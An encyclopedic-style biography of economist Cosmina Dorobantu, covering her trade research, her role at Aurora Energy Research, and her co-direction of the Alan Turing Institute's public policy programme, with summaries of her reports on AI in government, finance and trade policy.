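# Cosmina Dorobantu: economist and co-founder of the Alan Turing Institute's public policy programme

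## From Oxford economics and Google to the Alan Turing Institute (to 2018)

Cosmina Dorobantu is an economist who works on how governments can use artificial intelligence (AI) and how they should regulate it. She is Professor in Practice at the Data Science Institute of the London School of Economics (LSE), a post that LSE (2025) announced in September 2025. She came from the Alan Turing Institute (the Turing), the UK's national institute for data science and AI, where she and the political scientist Helen Margetts had set up and directed a research programme on AI for the public sector. Several online profiles still give her old title of Turing co-director.

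Before joining the Turing, she trained in international economics, worked at Google and helped start an energy company. Her profiles are short and mostly undated, so the order of these jobs is clearer than their dates.

### Economics at Oxford

Dorobantu holds an MPhil (a master's degree) with distinction and a DPhil (a doctorate), both in economics, from the University of Oxford. The International Growth Centre's profile, *Cosmina Dorobantu*, lists both degrees without dates and describes her as a senior adviser to the economic research centre. Her fields were international economics and econometrics (the use of statistics to test economic claims), according to *Cosmina Dorobantu*, a speaker profile from the technology festival CogX.

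Her first listed paper belongs to those fields. In *Re‐entering Europe*, Clausing and Dorobantu (2005) examined what drew foreign companies to invest in Central and Eastern Europe in the first decade after communism. They started from a model of firms that choose locations to maximise profit, then tested which factors accounted for the choices multinational firms had made within Europe. Market size and costs mattered, as earlier theory suggested. Key announcements by the European Union (EU) about the accession process also had statistically significant and sizeable effects on investment in the candidate countries. Because an announcement does not immediately change a country's wages or its number of customers, this response suggests that firms were investing in the expectation of membership.

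The paper has 64 citations on EconPapers, an index of economics publications, more than any of her other papers there. Her entry, *Details about Cosmina L. Dorobantu*, lists only one other item from before 2018. She arrived at the Turing with a doctorate and considerable business experience, but a shorter publication list than a career academic would have.

### Google and Aurora Energy Research

Her career began at Google, according to the International Growth Centre. She stayed for five years and worked on Eastern Europe, the Middle East and Africa, "defining the company's investment and business strategy" for those markets, according to *Cosmina Dorobantu*, a profile from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington. Little else about the job is public. None of her profiles gives the years, her job title or a particular decision she worked on,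 and the wording leaves unclear whether she led the strategy for the region or belonged to a team that did. If she left Google before her next venture began in March 2013, she must have started there by early 2008, but the two jobs may have overlapped.

That venture was Aurora Energy Research, an Oxford company which, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Aurora Energy Research (DE)*, sells forecasts, reports and consultancy on European and global energy markets. Such a business is built around a computer model of the electricity system. A typical model starts with a country's power stations and what each costs to run, then adds assumptions about demand, fuel prices, the weather and government policy. For each hour, it adds stations in order of running cost, cheapest first, until supply meets demand. The running cost of the last station added sets the price. If wind and nuclear plants cover most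 of the demand on a winter evening and gas plants costing £70 per megawatt-hour cover the rest, the price is £70 for everyone. If investors build enough wind farms to replace the gas in that hour, the price falls. Repeating the calculation over many future years produces a price forecast, which can help an investor judge whether a new wind farm would pay for itself and a government judge how much subsidy it would need.

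Companies House's *Aurora Energy Research Limited*, the company's entry in the UK's official register, records that Dorobantu became a director on 13 March 2013. Endole's *Aurora Energy Research*, a business-data listing, gives the same day as the date of incorporation. The economist John Feddersen, later the chief executive, was the only other person to join the board that day, which fits his recollection, in a tenth-anniversary message from Aurora Energy Research, that the company grew from "a team of two". Three Oxford academics joined later in 2013: Cameron Hepburn in June, and Dieter Helm and Colin Mayer in September. Dorobantu resigned as a director on 4 June 2014, the day another economist, Benjamin Irons, joined the board.

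She therefore has a solid claim to be a co-founder, though she spent only a little under fifteen months on the board. Aurora published its first report on the security of Britain's power supply during that time, in October 2013. Feddersen believes the report influenced how the country approached the question over the following decade, though he credits no individual author. Her LSE profile describes Aurora as "now Europe's largest dedicated power analytics provider", which is also how the company describes itself. Most of its growth, to almost 500 staff by its tenth anniversary, came after she left the board. The register covers directors and company secretaries, not employees, so she may have continued to work for Aurora in another role. Her profiles give no detailed account of the three and a half years between her resignation and her arrival at the Turing.

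### Measuring online shopping with Google data

While she was an Aurora director, Dorobantu also published research with the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Commission wanted a Digital Single Market, in which shoppers could buy from a website in another member state as easily as from one at home. Ten years after the EU's main law on electronic commerce, online sales still made up less than 4% of European trade. The Commission had set a target for half of all citizens to buy online by 2015 and a fifth to buy across borders.

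Cowgill, Dorobantu and Martens (2013), in *Does online trade live up to the promise of a borderless world?*, tried to measure how far national borders still held shoppers back. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, issued the 22-page study as a working paper in September 2013. The data came from Google, and the method was the gravity model, a standard tool of trade economics. It takes its name from physics: two countries trade more the larger their economies are, and less the further apart they lie. In its textbook form, with logarithms, the equation is

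ln(trade between *i* and *j*) = *a* + *b* ln(size of *i*) + *c* ln(size of *j*) − *d* ln(distance) + *h* × home + error

where "home" equals 1 if buyer and seller are in the same country and 0 if they are not. Economists estimate *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* and *h* from the data. The interesting number is *h*, because it captures the extra trade within a country that size and distance cannot explain. They call this extra trade home bias. If *h* came out at 2, to take an invented figure, people would buy about seven times as much from domestic sellers as from equally large and equally distant foreign ones, since *e*² is roughly 7.4.

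Cowgill and colleagues made two such comparisons. They first compared each member state's domestic trade to its trade with other member states and found a strong home bias, as earlier economists had for ordinary trade in goods. They then treated the EU as a single home market, compared its internal trade to its trade with the rest of the world, and found an equally strong bias. Europeans tended to shop in their own country, and those who shopped abroad tended to stay inside the EU.

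For the Commission, the preference for domestic websites suggested that the single market was not working well online, while the preference for EU sellers over outside ones suggested that it was working to some degree. The results therefore gave no unambiguous evidence of its strength or weakness. There were indications that home bias was lower in a comparable cross-border setting in North America, which would mean that Europe had room to improve, but the limits of the data and the method prevented a more detailed analysis.

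Home bias also measures the combined effect of everything that discourages shoppers from buying abroad, including language, delivery costs, consumer law and habit. CogX describes the work as "quantifying the impediments to cross-border e-commerce", which is fair only if it means their combined effect and not each obstacle separately. The same profile claims that the findings informed the EU's package of digital policies and that this was the first use of Google data in policy design at EU level, but a speaker's biography is weak evidence for either claim. The first is plausible, since the Commission's own researchers issued the study, but a paper with no clear verdict on the single market could hardly have settled what to do about it.

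Dorobantu returned to platform data with the same co-author five years later. In *Competition and Specificity in Market Design*, Cowgill and Dorobantu (2018) studied an online advertising exchange that had begun to let advertisers target particular cities or postal areas. Finer targeting has a drawback for the exchange, because it splits one large market with many bidders into small ones with few. The platform had introduced the feature only in selected areas, and the way it selected them let the researchers use a regression discontinuity design. They compared places on either side of a cut-off, which should be alike in most respects except for the new feature. The exchange delivered fewer adverts in the areas with finer targeting, and average prices fell. Revenue growth still rose, mainly because people clicked on the adverts more often and new advertisers joined.

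By then she had moved to the Turing. The advertising paper has little to do with government, but like the shopping study, it reflects her interest, as described by CogX, in using unconventional data to improve policymakers' understanding of the world.

### The Turing, the Oxford Internet Institute and Helen Margetts

Five universities (Cambridge, Edinburgh, Oxford, University College London and Warwick) and the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a public body that funds research, created the Turing in 2015. Its original subject was data science. According to the institute, it added AI in 2017 on a government recommendation, and eight more universities joined in 2018. Much of its strength lay in this network. In September 2019 it had more than 400 Turing Fellows, compared with about 70 researchers based at the institute itself.

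One of those fellows was Helen Margetts. She had a degree in mathematics and had worked as a programmer and systems analyst at Rank Xerox before she turned to the study of politics, completing a doctorate in government at LSE in 1996. She became a professor of political science at University College London and directed its School of Public Policy. In 2004 she moved to the Oxford Internet Institute (OII), a University of Oxford department that studies the internet and society, and she was its director from October 2011 to April 2018. The OII's page *Professor Helen Margetts* also lists a series of reports on government and the internet that she worked on between 1999 and 2009 for the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog. She had been studying how governments use computers for two decades when the Turing took up the subject. The pairing with Dorobantu made sense on paper,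 since Margetts had long studied government, while Dorobantu had built things in business and could handle large commercial datasets.

The idea of joining data science to government predates the programme. In May 2016 Margetts wrote on The Policy and Internet Blog about a Turing and OII summit on data science for government. By early 2018 the Turing was advising a ministry on a planned Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. It was also working with the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, on how organisations should explain decisions they make with AI. It had no team working solely on public policy.

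### Setting up the programme in 2018

Dorobantu joined in January 2018 to build that team, "starting from scratch" in the words of ITIF. The programme launched publicly on 9 May, a few weeks after Margetts's term at the Oxford Internet Institute (OII) ended. The OII's announcement, *OII's Professor Helen Margetts to lead new programme* (2018), names Margetts as programme director and does not mention Dorobantu. According to the announcement, the programme would work with policymakers on long-running social problems, develop ethical foundations for the use of data in policy, and restore government's old role as a leader in technology. In it, Margetts acknowledged that data science and AI could be "technically daunting for government" and could bring new moral dilemmas and bias.

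Dorobantu's absence from the announcement is weak evidence against her claim to have co-founded the programme, since she had already been in post for four months. UKAuthority's *Promoting data science and AI in public policy*, a later interview, treats her and Margetts as co-founders, as does LSE. Margetts probably held the senior post and represented the programme in public while Dorobantu did much of the work of setting it up, but nobody has published an account of how they divided the work. The programme was publicly funded, mostly by the research council that had helped to create the Turing.

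The founders spent the early period asking officials what they needed. In Dorobantu's *Rethink government with data science and AI* (2022), slides from a winter school in 2020 that a European Commission website posted later, she describes meetings with hundreds of policymakers. The team wanted to know which questions kept officials up at night and why they could not answer them, what data and expertise they had, and whether the Turing was in a position to help. It also asked about the likely effect on society and the ethical problems. Four aims came out of this:

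- to use data science and AI to inform policymaking
- to improve public services
- to build ethical foundations for the use of these technologies in policy
- to contribute to the policy that governs them

The last aim was not in the launch announcement, although Alan Wilson, then the Turing's chief executive, spoke there of promoting good regulation. This aim meant the programme would advise on both using and controlling AI. The first team's seven members came from fields including economics, political science, law and philosophy, and the team grew into a much larger research group.

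Dorobantu's title changed as the programme grew. On 5 June 2018, a month after the launch, Margetts and Dorobantu (2018) published *Digital power needs an ethical perspective*, which Margetts signed as programme director and Dorobantu as policy fellow. *Digital power needs an ethical perspective* explained to readers in public finance how "data intensive technology", their term for data science and AI together, could serve the social good if its users resolved the ethical dilemmas as well as getting the algorithms right. By 2019 Dorobantu was deputy director, the title Trendall used when quoting her in *Civil Service World*, a magazine for UK officials, and she still had it at the winter school in 2020. By 2022 she was co-director, according to *Rethinking Government with AI*, an event page from the Spanish foundation Fundación Rafael del Pino. The exact date of the promotion is not public.

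She was also a research associate of the Oxford Internet Institute from 2018. The institute's website is one source of the confusion about her present job. Its research group page, *Governing in the Age of AI*, lists her as deputy director of the Turing programme in one line and as co-director in the next. It also says she joined the Turing "five years ago", which would date the entry to about 2023.

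## Building the public policy programme, 2018 to 2024

The first team of seven was too small to do all the research that officials wanted, so it mostly connected public bodies with academics. By about autumn 2019, according to Dorobantu's winter-school slides, 70 bodies had asked for help, including 13 government departments, nine local authorities and eight police forces. The team had set up more than 25 projects involving more than 65 researchers from ten universities. The work served the programme's four aims, which included informing policy and shaping the rules for AI.

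Officials needed outside help partly because they had few specialists of their own. A count of LinkedIn profiles in the same slides, from October 2019, showed 37 data scientists at the Department for Education and one at the Department of Health and Social Care, though it missed anyone without a profile. Dorobantu added that government could not match private salaries and struggled to judge its contractors' work.

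### Build once, then hand over

The Turing funded the team with money from UK Research and Innovation, the national research funder, and from grants for particular programmes. Dorobantu told UKAuthority in an interview from about 2022 that this funding gave her researchers enough slack to respond quickly and to do some projects for free.

She also explained there why a research institute should not act like a consultancy, "building the same system for 20 different departments". Her researchers wanted to build a system once. Officials would then learn from what others had done, and the programme would "train them up and hand it off to them". One reason was presumably that researchers had nothing new to study in a second copy of a system. The other was to avoid waste, as Dorobantu had noticed that officials who wanted a machine learning system tended to adapt one from their own department,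 even when they could have learned more from another department.

The arrangement works only if someone in the department can run the system after the researchers leave, so training matters as much as the software. In 2019 some departments would have had very few people to train. The programme also held back from some work. Dorobantu said she would not yet dare offer councils a system for identifying children at risk.

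### Growth in figures

Published figures for the programme's size measure different things, and few have a firm date. The largest are in her current LSE staff profile, *Professor Cosmina Dorobantu*.

| Date | Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| About autumn 2019 | 7 | Staff overseeing the programme | Dorobantu |
| About autumn 2019 | 65+ | Academics working on its projects | Dorobantu |
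| About autumn 2019 | 70 | Public bodies that had asked for help | Dorobantu |
| Undated, probably before late 2022 | 40+ | Full-time employees | ITIF |
| Undated, probably before late 2022 | 70+ | Affiliated researchers | ITIF |
| 2022 | 50+ | Full-time AI researchers | Fundación Rafael del Pino |
| 2022 | 70+ | Research projects | Fundación Rafael del Pino |
| 2025 or later, looking back | 55+ | Full-time researchers | LSE |
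| 2025 or later, looking back | 100+ | Public bodies it had worked with | LSE |

The text of the ITIF profile is probably older than the April 2024 event listed on the same page. It gives Dorobantu a current seat on a financial forum that finished in 2021 and omits the London board she joined in November 2022. If the profile dated from 2024, the staff would appear to have shrunk. With the earlier date, the full-time staff seems to have grown from seven to more than 50 in about three years and then levelled off. The rise from 70 public bodies to more than 100 is harder to interpret, because some bodies that asked for help may not have received it.

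LSE calls the programme the world's largest for research on AI in the public sector, but gives no ranking or comparative figures. Dorobantu, who like LSE is not an independent source, told UKAuthority, more narrowly, that other countries had university centres but no national group of researchers dedicated to government work.

### Five projects

Dorobantu was most proud of the guidance on using AI in the public sector, written by David Leslie, who became the Turing's director of ethics and responsible innovation research. *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* appeared in June 2019 and became the UK government's official guidance on the subject. It gives public bodies a set of values, principles for putting them into practice and a governance framework for checking that a project team has followed them.

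In her slides, Dorobantu introduces the guidance with a failed use of facial recognition by London's Metropolitan Police at the 2017 Notting Hill Carnival. The software produced 35 matches, of which 30 were plainly wrong. Officers stopped five people, but only one was a correct match, and that person was no longer wanted because the police list was out of date. Dorobantu calls Leslie's work the most comprehensive guidance of its kind in the world, though she was praising a programme she directed. The international work that followed is better evidence of the guidance's reach. Dorobantu said the team had been "an integral part" of UNESCO's first agreement on AI ethics, and Leslie sits on the UNESCO expert group that steers its implementation, according to the AI Standards Hub. The programme's publicity does not show how often British officials followed the guidance.

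Leslie also led the work behind a human rights assessment for the Council of Europe, a 46-country human rights organisation separate from the EU. An assessor first examines the setting in which an AI system will operate, then consults the people it may affect. The assessor next judges how serious and likely the harms to human rights, democracy and the rule of law would be, and plans how to reduce them. The Alan Turing Institute announced in December 2024 that the Council had adopted the method. It is guidance, so member states have no duty to use it.

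The AI Standards Hub deals with more technical rules. Standards are agreed documents that specify things such as how a company should test its system or record what it does, and regulators can refer to them instead of writing every detail into law. The Turing led the pilot, working with Britain's national standards body and the National Physical Laboratory. The hub shares information about AI standards and does research on them. Some of its staff belonged to the Turing's AI governance team. Florian Ostmann headed that team, according to *AI in Financial Services* (Ostmann, 2023), his slide presentation of a report he had written with Dorobantu.

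With Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, the programme built the Online Harms Observatory, a dashboard of findings about abuse and other online dangers. The programme had already used machine learning to measure online hate speech, and Margetts was working with the researchers Bertie Vidgen and Taha Yasseri on how terror attacks affect it. In August 2022, a joint study with Ofcom found that seven in ten Premier League footballers had received abuse on Twitter. Jonathan Bright, later a co-author of Dorobantu's, came to lead the Turing's research on online safety and its work on AI in public services. LSE says the programme informed the Online Safety Act, the 2023 law that Ofcom enforces. The partnership makes this plausible, but LSE does not identify any clause that the research changed.

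The least documented of the five is a model of the labour market for the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy. Dorobantu told UKAuthority that the work, which was still under way, involved bringing data together for the model. She wanted models that linked policy areas. During the pandemic, she said, epidemiologists and economists had used separate models, so nobody could see how a health measure would affect the economy or how an economic measure would affect health.

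Her slides describe one technique for such problems, agent computing. An agent model of traffic simulates each vehicle and lets jams emerge from their movements, whereas an older model might calculate congestion from population and road capacity. The programme used the technique in a tool that helps developing countries set priorities. The tool models a central authority that divides a budget among policy areas, officials who may divert some of the money, and links through which progress in one area affects others. Official data do not show the spending priorities behind a country's results, but researchers can look for them by running the model. The United Nations Development Programme backed the tool in 2020. The department that wanted the labour market model no longer exists, and that model has no comparable public outcome.

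Dorobantu and Margetts hired the team, found the partners and oversaw the projects. They deserve much of the credit for the programme, but that does not make Dorobantu an author of Leslie's guidance or the designer of the Ofcom dashboard. Her own contribution is easier to see in three policy reports that carry her name.

### AI in financial services

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of UK financial firms, announced its partnership with the Turing in July 2019, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *AI in Financial Services* (2021). The partnership resulted in a report by Ostmann and Dorobantu, also titled *AI in Financial Services* (2021), which drew on six workshops with people from the industry and set out what firms should be able to explain about their AI, to whom and why.

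They separate system transparency, which concerns how a model turns inputs into outputs, from process transparency, which concerns how a firm designed, tested and used it. Either kind may serve people inside the firm or outsiders such as customers and regulators. To show what full transparency would look like, they invent a credit score *Y* that depends only on weekly income *X* in pounds:

*Y* = 200 + 0.5*X*

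Anyone can see from the equation which information counts and how much, and that a score of 600 requires an income of £800 a week. A customer on that income who gets a 3% pay rise, or £24, gains 12 points. Even an expert may be unable to work this out from the formula for a complex machine learning model.

Firms can then use explainability methods, which typically involve changing the inputs slightly and measuring how the output changes. Ostmann and Dorobantu think firms can reliably use these methods to tell a customer what would have to change for a loan application to succeed. The methods are less reliable for explaining how the whole model works, because many of them rely on a simpler approximation of it, and a firm that forgets this may trust a system it does not understand.

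The report argues that simpler models can often match the accuracy that is usually cited in defence of complex ones, and that where they cannot, a firm may do better to accept some loss of accuracy. Although the report states that it takes no position for or against AI, this argument amounts to a presumption in favour of models that people can read, at least where the stakes are high. The report offers a framework without new measurements, so it cannot show how often lenders would have to choose between accuracy and readability.

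### Common regulatory capacity for AI

The second report, *Common regulatory capacity for AI* (2022), moved from firms to their regulators. Aitken, Leslie and colleagues wrote it for the Office for AI, then a government unit, after interviews with staff at regulators of different sizes. Ostmann, Margetts and Dorobantu were among the six authors.

Regulators had to supervise the use of AI in their sectors, and they could also use it in their own work. In its summary of the report, the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin gives the example of the UK's competition authority, which had built machine learning tools to spot possible breaches of consumer law online. Most regulators had no such tools. The interviews showed gaps in readiness for both tasks, and regulators faced much the same obstacles. They had too little knowledge, money and coordination, and they struggled to attract and keep skilled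 staff.

Because regulators faced the same obstacles, the authors proposed a shared hub that would train staff, build common tools and look for risks that fell between their remits. Membership would be voluntary, and government would have to help fund the hub. The host should be a politically independent centre of excellence in AI with expertise from many disciplines. The Alan Turing Institute closely fitted that description, so it had an interest in the recommendation. The case for pooling scarce experts is still good, particularly for small regulators that could never afford their own team.

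### Trade agreements and source code

Ostmann and Dorobantu had noted that some firms could not inspect the AI tools they bought because the source code, the instructions that programmers write, was a trade secret. The third report, *AI governance and the future of digital trade policy* (Jones, Collins and colleagues, 2024), dealt with treaties that can keep source code from governments too. It grew out of a workshop in Oxford and evidence to a House of Lords inquiry. Dorobantu was one of eight authors, most of them specialists in law or trade, and the report connected her early research on digital trade with the Turing's work on regulation.

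Many recent trade agreements bar governments from making foreign companies disclose source code as a condition of selling their software. Governments introduced the clause to stop states from forcing companies to surrender their technology. It now causes trouble for AI auditors, who learn less if they can only feed a system inputs and look at its answers than if they can examine its workings. The agreements do not define "source code", so the ban might even extend to the interfaces through which outsiders run basic tests.

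The exceptions vary by agreement. The CPTPP, a trade pact of mostly Pacific countries that the UK has joined, lets a government require changes to code but does not expressly let it demand access. The UK's newer agreement with Ukraine allows access for regulators, courts and designated assessment bodies. It does not cover a trade union that wants to examine a hiring system before an employer introduces it, and it may not cover the private auditors the UK hoped to rely on.

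Technology companies defend the clause as protection against being forced to disclose source code. Jones and colleagues answer that the governments known for forcing disclosure have not signed treaties containing the clause, and that a company cannot normally invoke it itself. They would drop the clause and rely on trade secrets law, which companies can enforce directly, though they admit that a weakness of this option is its dependence on foreign courts. If the clause stays, they want a narrow definition of source code and wider exceptions for regulation.

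The evidence of actual harm was weaker than the legal argument because the UK had no full system of AI audits for a treaty to obstruct. The best example came from the EU, which narrowed its AI Act during drafting to stay consistent with its trade commitments. The United States had stopped supporting such clauses in 2023, and New Zealand had stopped negotiating them.

### Advisory posts

Dorobantu also advised public bodies directly. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Public-Private Forum final report* (2022) lists her among 21 members whom the Bank and the FCA chose from more than 100 applicants. The forum opened in October 2020 and met for a year to discuss the safe use of AI in finance. She and Philip Treleaven of University College London were the only members from a university or research institute. The members concluded that most risks from AI models were familiar but made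 harder to manage by scale, speed and complexity, and that many could be traced to the data. They also reported that AI credit-card models could predict up to 10% better than logistic regression, a standard and fairly simple statistical method. This complicates the case for simple models in Dorobantu's 2021 report but does not refute it, because some readable models perform better than logistic regression. The forum's report did not bind either regulator, but they promised a discussion paper on how existing rules applied to AI.

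Dorobantu belonged to a government advisory group on digital and telecoms trade, and later sat on the Department for International Trade's Trade and Economy Panel. The panel was meant to strengthen the department's economic analysis, according to the Cambridge Faculty of Economics, which also had a member on it. LSE says Dorobantu advised on digital trade and the effects of AI on commerce. The panel's work was less public than the forum's, so her influence on it is harder to judge.

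Her third post was in local government, as a member of the Data for London Advisory Board (Mayor of London, 2022, *Mayor cements London as new centre for data innovation*). The board was to meet four times a year and advise the city's chief digital officer on a data strategy and a new platform. She attended the first meeting, on 15 November (Greater London Authority, 2022, minutes). The platform opened in July 2025 as the Data for London Library, with more than 5,100 datasets (Horton, 2025, *Mayor of London launches Data for London Library*). It links to data that councils, the transport authority and other bodies already hold, so that people can search it in one place.

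## Her case for AI in government, 2019 to January 2025

Dorobantu made her case for AI in government in a few short texts, nearly all written with Margetts. She and Margetts wanted governments to use data-intensive technologies for work that officials do badly, such as tracing how a decision about health affects schools, and to build the expertise to do so fairly. By 2024 they were also promoting the automation of routine paperwork, which they had played down two years earlier.

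### Five tasks for AI

In *Rethink government with AI*, a three-page *Nature* article, Margetts and Dorobantu (2019) urged policymakers to use data to make public services responsive, efficient and fair. In her winter-school slides the next year, Dorobantu sorted the tasks AI could do for policymakers into five groups.

Dorobantu and Margetts (2021) explained the same five groups to general readers in *AI for policy*. They began with AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in four of five games in 2016. They argued that stories like this had taught people to see AI as a race between machines and humans, when the more useful question was how the two could work together for the public good.

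The first task was simulation. Researchers were moving towards digital replicas of whole economies, on which officials could test a policy before introducing it. The second was measurement, because official statistics take months or years to compile and machine learning can detect changes as they happen. A regulator could use prediction, the third, to identify which restaurants were likely to fail their next food safety inspection, or which water pipes were likely to crack. Personalisation would fit a treatment plan or a package of social care to the individual, much as Netflix recommends films. The fifth group, ethics and governance, is really a condition that the other four must meet, although Dorobantu and Margetts suggested that a carefully built system could also uncover bias in human decisions instead of copying it.

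Most of this described what AI could do. The essay's main evidence that people and AI do better together is that hate speech detection models improve significantly when human annotators work alongside them. The essay gives no figure for the improvement.

### Children at risk

The 2020 slides open with six benefits that AI could bring to government, the first of which is to "intervene early for children at risk". A year later, Dorobantu and Margetts wrote that critics were right to attack machine learning in child protection for ethical violations such as invading privacy and discriminating unlawfully. By about 2022, she had refused to offer councils such a system, which she told UKAuthority set her apart from "some of the private companies".

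Her main reason was that a council has records only of the families it has dealt with. Minorities are over-represented among them, while a white middle-class child at risk is less likely to come to the council's attention. In an invented example, two groups of families are the same size and each has 100 children at risk. Social workers have watched the first group more closely and know of 60 cases there, against 20 in the second. A model trained on the council's files will rate the risk in the first group as three times as high. If social workers then follow its scores, they will watch the first group even more closely, and the files will become more lopsided.

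She also pointed out that the files record risk and harm but omit the good things in a child's home, such as, perhaps, a dependable grandparent nearby. A better algorithm would not solve this, because the information was never recorded. She refused only "at this point", so the slide can be read as a long-term hope compatible with her refusal, but it carried no warning of this kind.

### Why companies' tools suit governments badly

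Her most developed argument about method appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2022, in a paper written with Margetts and the mathematician Ben MacArthur. *Resilient government requires data science reform* started with the history of public administration. From the 1980s, many governments had put economy first and borrowed management methods from business. They split up large departments and outsourced their technology, so they lost their own experts and found it harder to share data. The pandemic then showed how badly they coped with shocks. The three authors wanted governments to value resilience again, meaning the ability to adapt to a shock and carry on working.

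The available AI was poorly suited to this. Much of the field had set out to make machines do what humans can already do, and companies had paid for much of the progress. The resulting methods work best with a clear objective. A retailer can train a system to raise sales and measure whether sales rise. But a minister deciding whether to close schools in an epidemic has to weigh infections against lost learning and lost wages, with no agreed way to score the trade-off and no single expert who understands all three. MacArthur and colleagues proposed three methods for problems like this.

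Transfer learning applies what a model has learned in one area to another where data are scarce. A health department might train a model on cities with plentiful records, then adjust it with the few records it has from a rural district. This works only to the extent that the two places are similar. MacArthur and colleagues did not believe that collecting more data alone would solve government's problems, and they wanted citizens to have a central part in deciding how data were collected.

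An ensemble combines the output of several models that make different assumptions. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used one to forecast Covid-19 cases, hospital admissions and deaths. Suppose three models predict 800, 1,000 and 1,500 admissions and the true number is 1,120. The models miss by 320, 120 and 380, but their average, 1,100, misses by only 20. The errors mostly cancel because two predictions are too low and one is too high. If all three models had omitted the same new variant, averaging would not have helped.

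The third method is causal modelling, which they explained with the "ladder of causation" devised by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A job training scheme can illustrate its three rungs:

1. Association: are people who took the training more likely to be in work? In symbols this is P(work | training), the probability of work among those who trained.
2. Intervention: how many would be in work if the government put people through the training? Pearl writes this as P(work | do(training)). The two numbers differ if, for example, the most motivated people signed up first.
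3. Counterfactual: would a particular person who trained and then found a job have found one anyway?

Making policy means intervening, so it needs the second and third rungs. MacArthur and colleagues concluded that models limited to the first rung should not determine policy or inform high-stakes decisions. They also concluded that governments should prefer causal models to black boxes (models whose workings people cannot follow), "no matter how accurate" the black boxes are.

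### The argument and the AI of 2026

The article came out three months before ChatGPT, and general-purpose models have since made part of its account of AI out of date. A single model can now read an epidemiologist's report and an economist's, point out where they conflict and write the code for a simulation that joins them. MacArthur and colleagues thought human-imitating AI was poorly suited to work much like this. These models also use transfer learning on a huge scale, applying what they learned from general text to tasks for which a department may have hardly any data. It has become difficult to separate what humans do well from what machines should be doing.

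The point about causes has held up better. A language model can propose a causal model and test it, but it still needs data that distinguish causes from coincidences. A more capable language model also cannot settle how many lost school days are worth preventing one infection, because that is a political choice. Several copies of one language model make a poor ensemble because they are likely to make the same mistakes.

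The rule against black boxes is the hardest to reconcile with current practice, because nobody can fully trace how a large language model reaches an answer. Applied strictly, the rule would keep these models from making high-stakes decisions themselves, but they could still help analysts build a causal model that officials can inspect.

### Productivity and inequity

Margetts, Dorobantu and Bright (2024) addressed their *Political Quarterly* article, *How to Build Progressive Public Services with Data Science and Artificial Intelligence*, to the Labour government, which had just taken office with little money to spend. They described two ways to raise productivity. One was to automate small bureaucratic steps, such as checking photographs and sorting documents. They wrote that about 120 million of the one billion transactions that central government conducts with the public each year were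 highly automatable with AI.

In 2022 Dorobantu and her co-authors wanted reform to focus on what humans cannot do well, rather than on cutting costs by automating what they do well. The 2024 article kept this idea for policy decisions but gave automation equal emphasis. It reconciled the two with the argument that AI should take over tedious tasks and leave staff with more satisfying jobs.

The other way was to improve how government divides up its budget, then about £1.2 trillion a year. Like the programme's tool for developing countries, the model would include the effects of spending in one area on another. Suppose £1 million for children's health would raise a health score by three points and a school score by two, while the same sum for schools would raise the school score by four and leave the health score unchanged. If the two scores matter equally, spending on health does more good,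 with five points in total against four, but a comparison that ignored the side effects would favour schools.

Margetts and colleagues cited research on Colombia which found that optimising a tenth of public spending could improve the government's performance against its targets by up to 50%. That best case depends on policy areas actually affecting one another. If health and school results rise together only because richer districts do better on both, moving money between them will achieve less than the model predicts. By the standard of the 2022 article, a budget model would have to show that the links it assumes between policy areas are causal.

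The greatest fear was inequity. More than a million British children and their families had lacked an adequate device or connection at home during the pandemic, so a service delivered by chatbot could leave them out. Biased systems could treat some groups unfairly. In the United States, according to Margetts and colleagues, replacing workers with technology without retraining them explained 50 to 70% of the growth in wage inequality between 1980 and 2016. They made five recommendations:

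1. Bring the central digital and AI teams together in one centre of expertise.
2. Give every large department and agency a digital leader at the highest level, such as a director-general.
3. Set up a unit responsible for citizens' digital access, and treat that access as a critical public service.
4. Guide the public sector staff who already use generative AI, as only 32% of those surveyed felt they had clear guidance.
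5. Fund research on technology for the public sector, with new partners who can offer independent advice.

The government had already announced the first. The fifth would have suited the Turing, where all three authors then worked, but they also had a sound reason for it, since departments short of technical staff depended on their suppliers for advice. The three later discussed the article in *AI and Public Services*, the 13 February 2025 episode of the podcast UCL Uncovering Politics.

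### Evidence to Parliament

Dorobantu put much of this case to the all-party parliamentary group on AI, an informal group of MPs and peers, on 20 January 2025. The other five witnesses came from technology suppliers and the Ministry of Defence. According to the transcript, APPG AI's *AI & Government* (2025), she said that her doctorate, which followed her time at Google, used data from online platforms to study digital trade.

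She divided government's work into three tasks. The first was communicating with the public. Officials mostly wanted language models to answer queries or summarise consultations, and she worried that every agency would build its own tool. She was more interested in a new, continuous exchange in which government could learn from citizens on a large scale.

The second task was granting rights, such as a passport or a benefit. Many officials wanted to automate the whole process, but she said that she generally saw public backlash and poor design in such projects. She advised officials to treat a passport application as a series of "micro-transactions", such as validating the photo, and to automate those, though she admitted that this was unglamorous.

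The third area was policymaking. More than 52,000 decisions determine how the UK allocates its public money each year, and she wanted economic models that could answer practical questions about them, such as whether a local economy could absorb the workers if a large company closed, and which of them could most easily retrain.

She chose to answer only the group's question about efficiency, so her evidence contains little on risk. *From passports to policymaking*, a sponsored LabourList article with no named author, repeated much of the evidence almost word for word in August 2025 and added a passage on inequality. Dorobantu appears to have made no public statement on the risks of advanced AI. Her nearest remark is the complaint she made with Margetts in 2021 that the hype about humans against machines is misplaced.

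### Where the 120 million comes from

The number comes from a Turing programme study whose eight authors included Margetts and Bright but not Dorobantu. *AI for bureaucratic productivity* (Straub, Hashem and colleagues, 2024) lists 377 services from 57 central government organisations and estimates that they handle 965 million transactions a year. More than 600 million of these come from one service, which checks whether a vehicle is taxed. Number-plate cameras and insurers account for many of the checks, so most of the billion transactions involve no paperwork for an official.

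The researchers then picked out the 201 services in which an official has to make a decision. These handle 143 million transactions. For each service, they read the government's web page, worked out what staff would have to do and matched it to a standard list of 193 tasks. They scored the service by its share of routine tasks:

score = routine tasks ÷ all tasks

A service with six routine tasks out of eight scores 0.75, the threshold for "highly automatable". Services at or above that threshold handled 84% of the 143 million transactions, or about 120 million.

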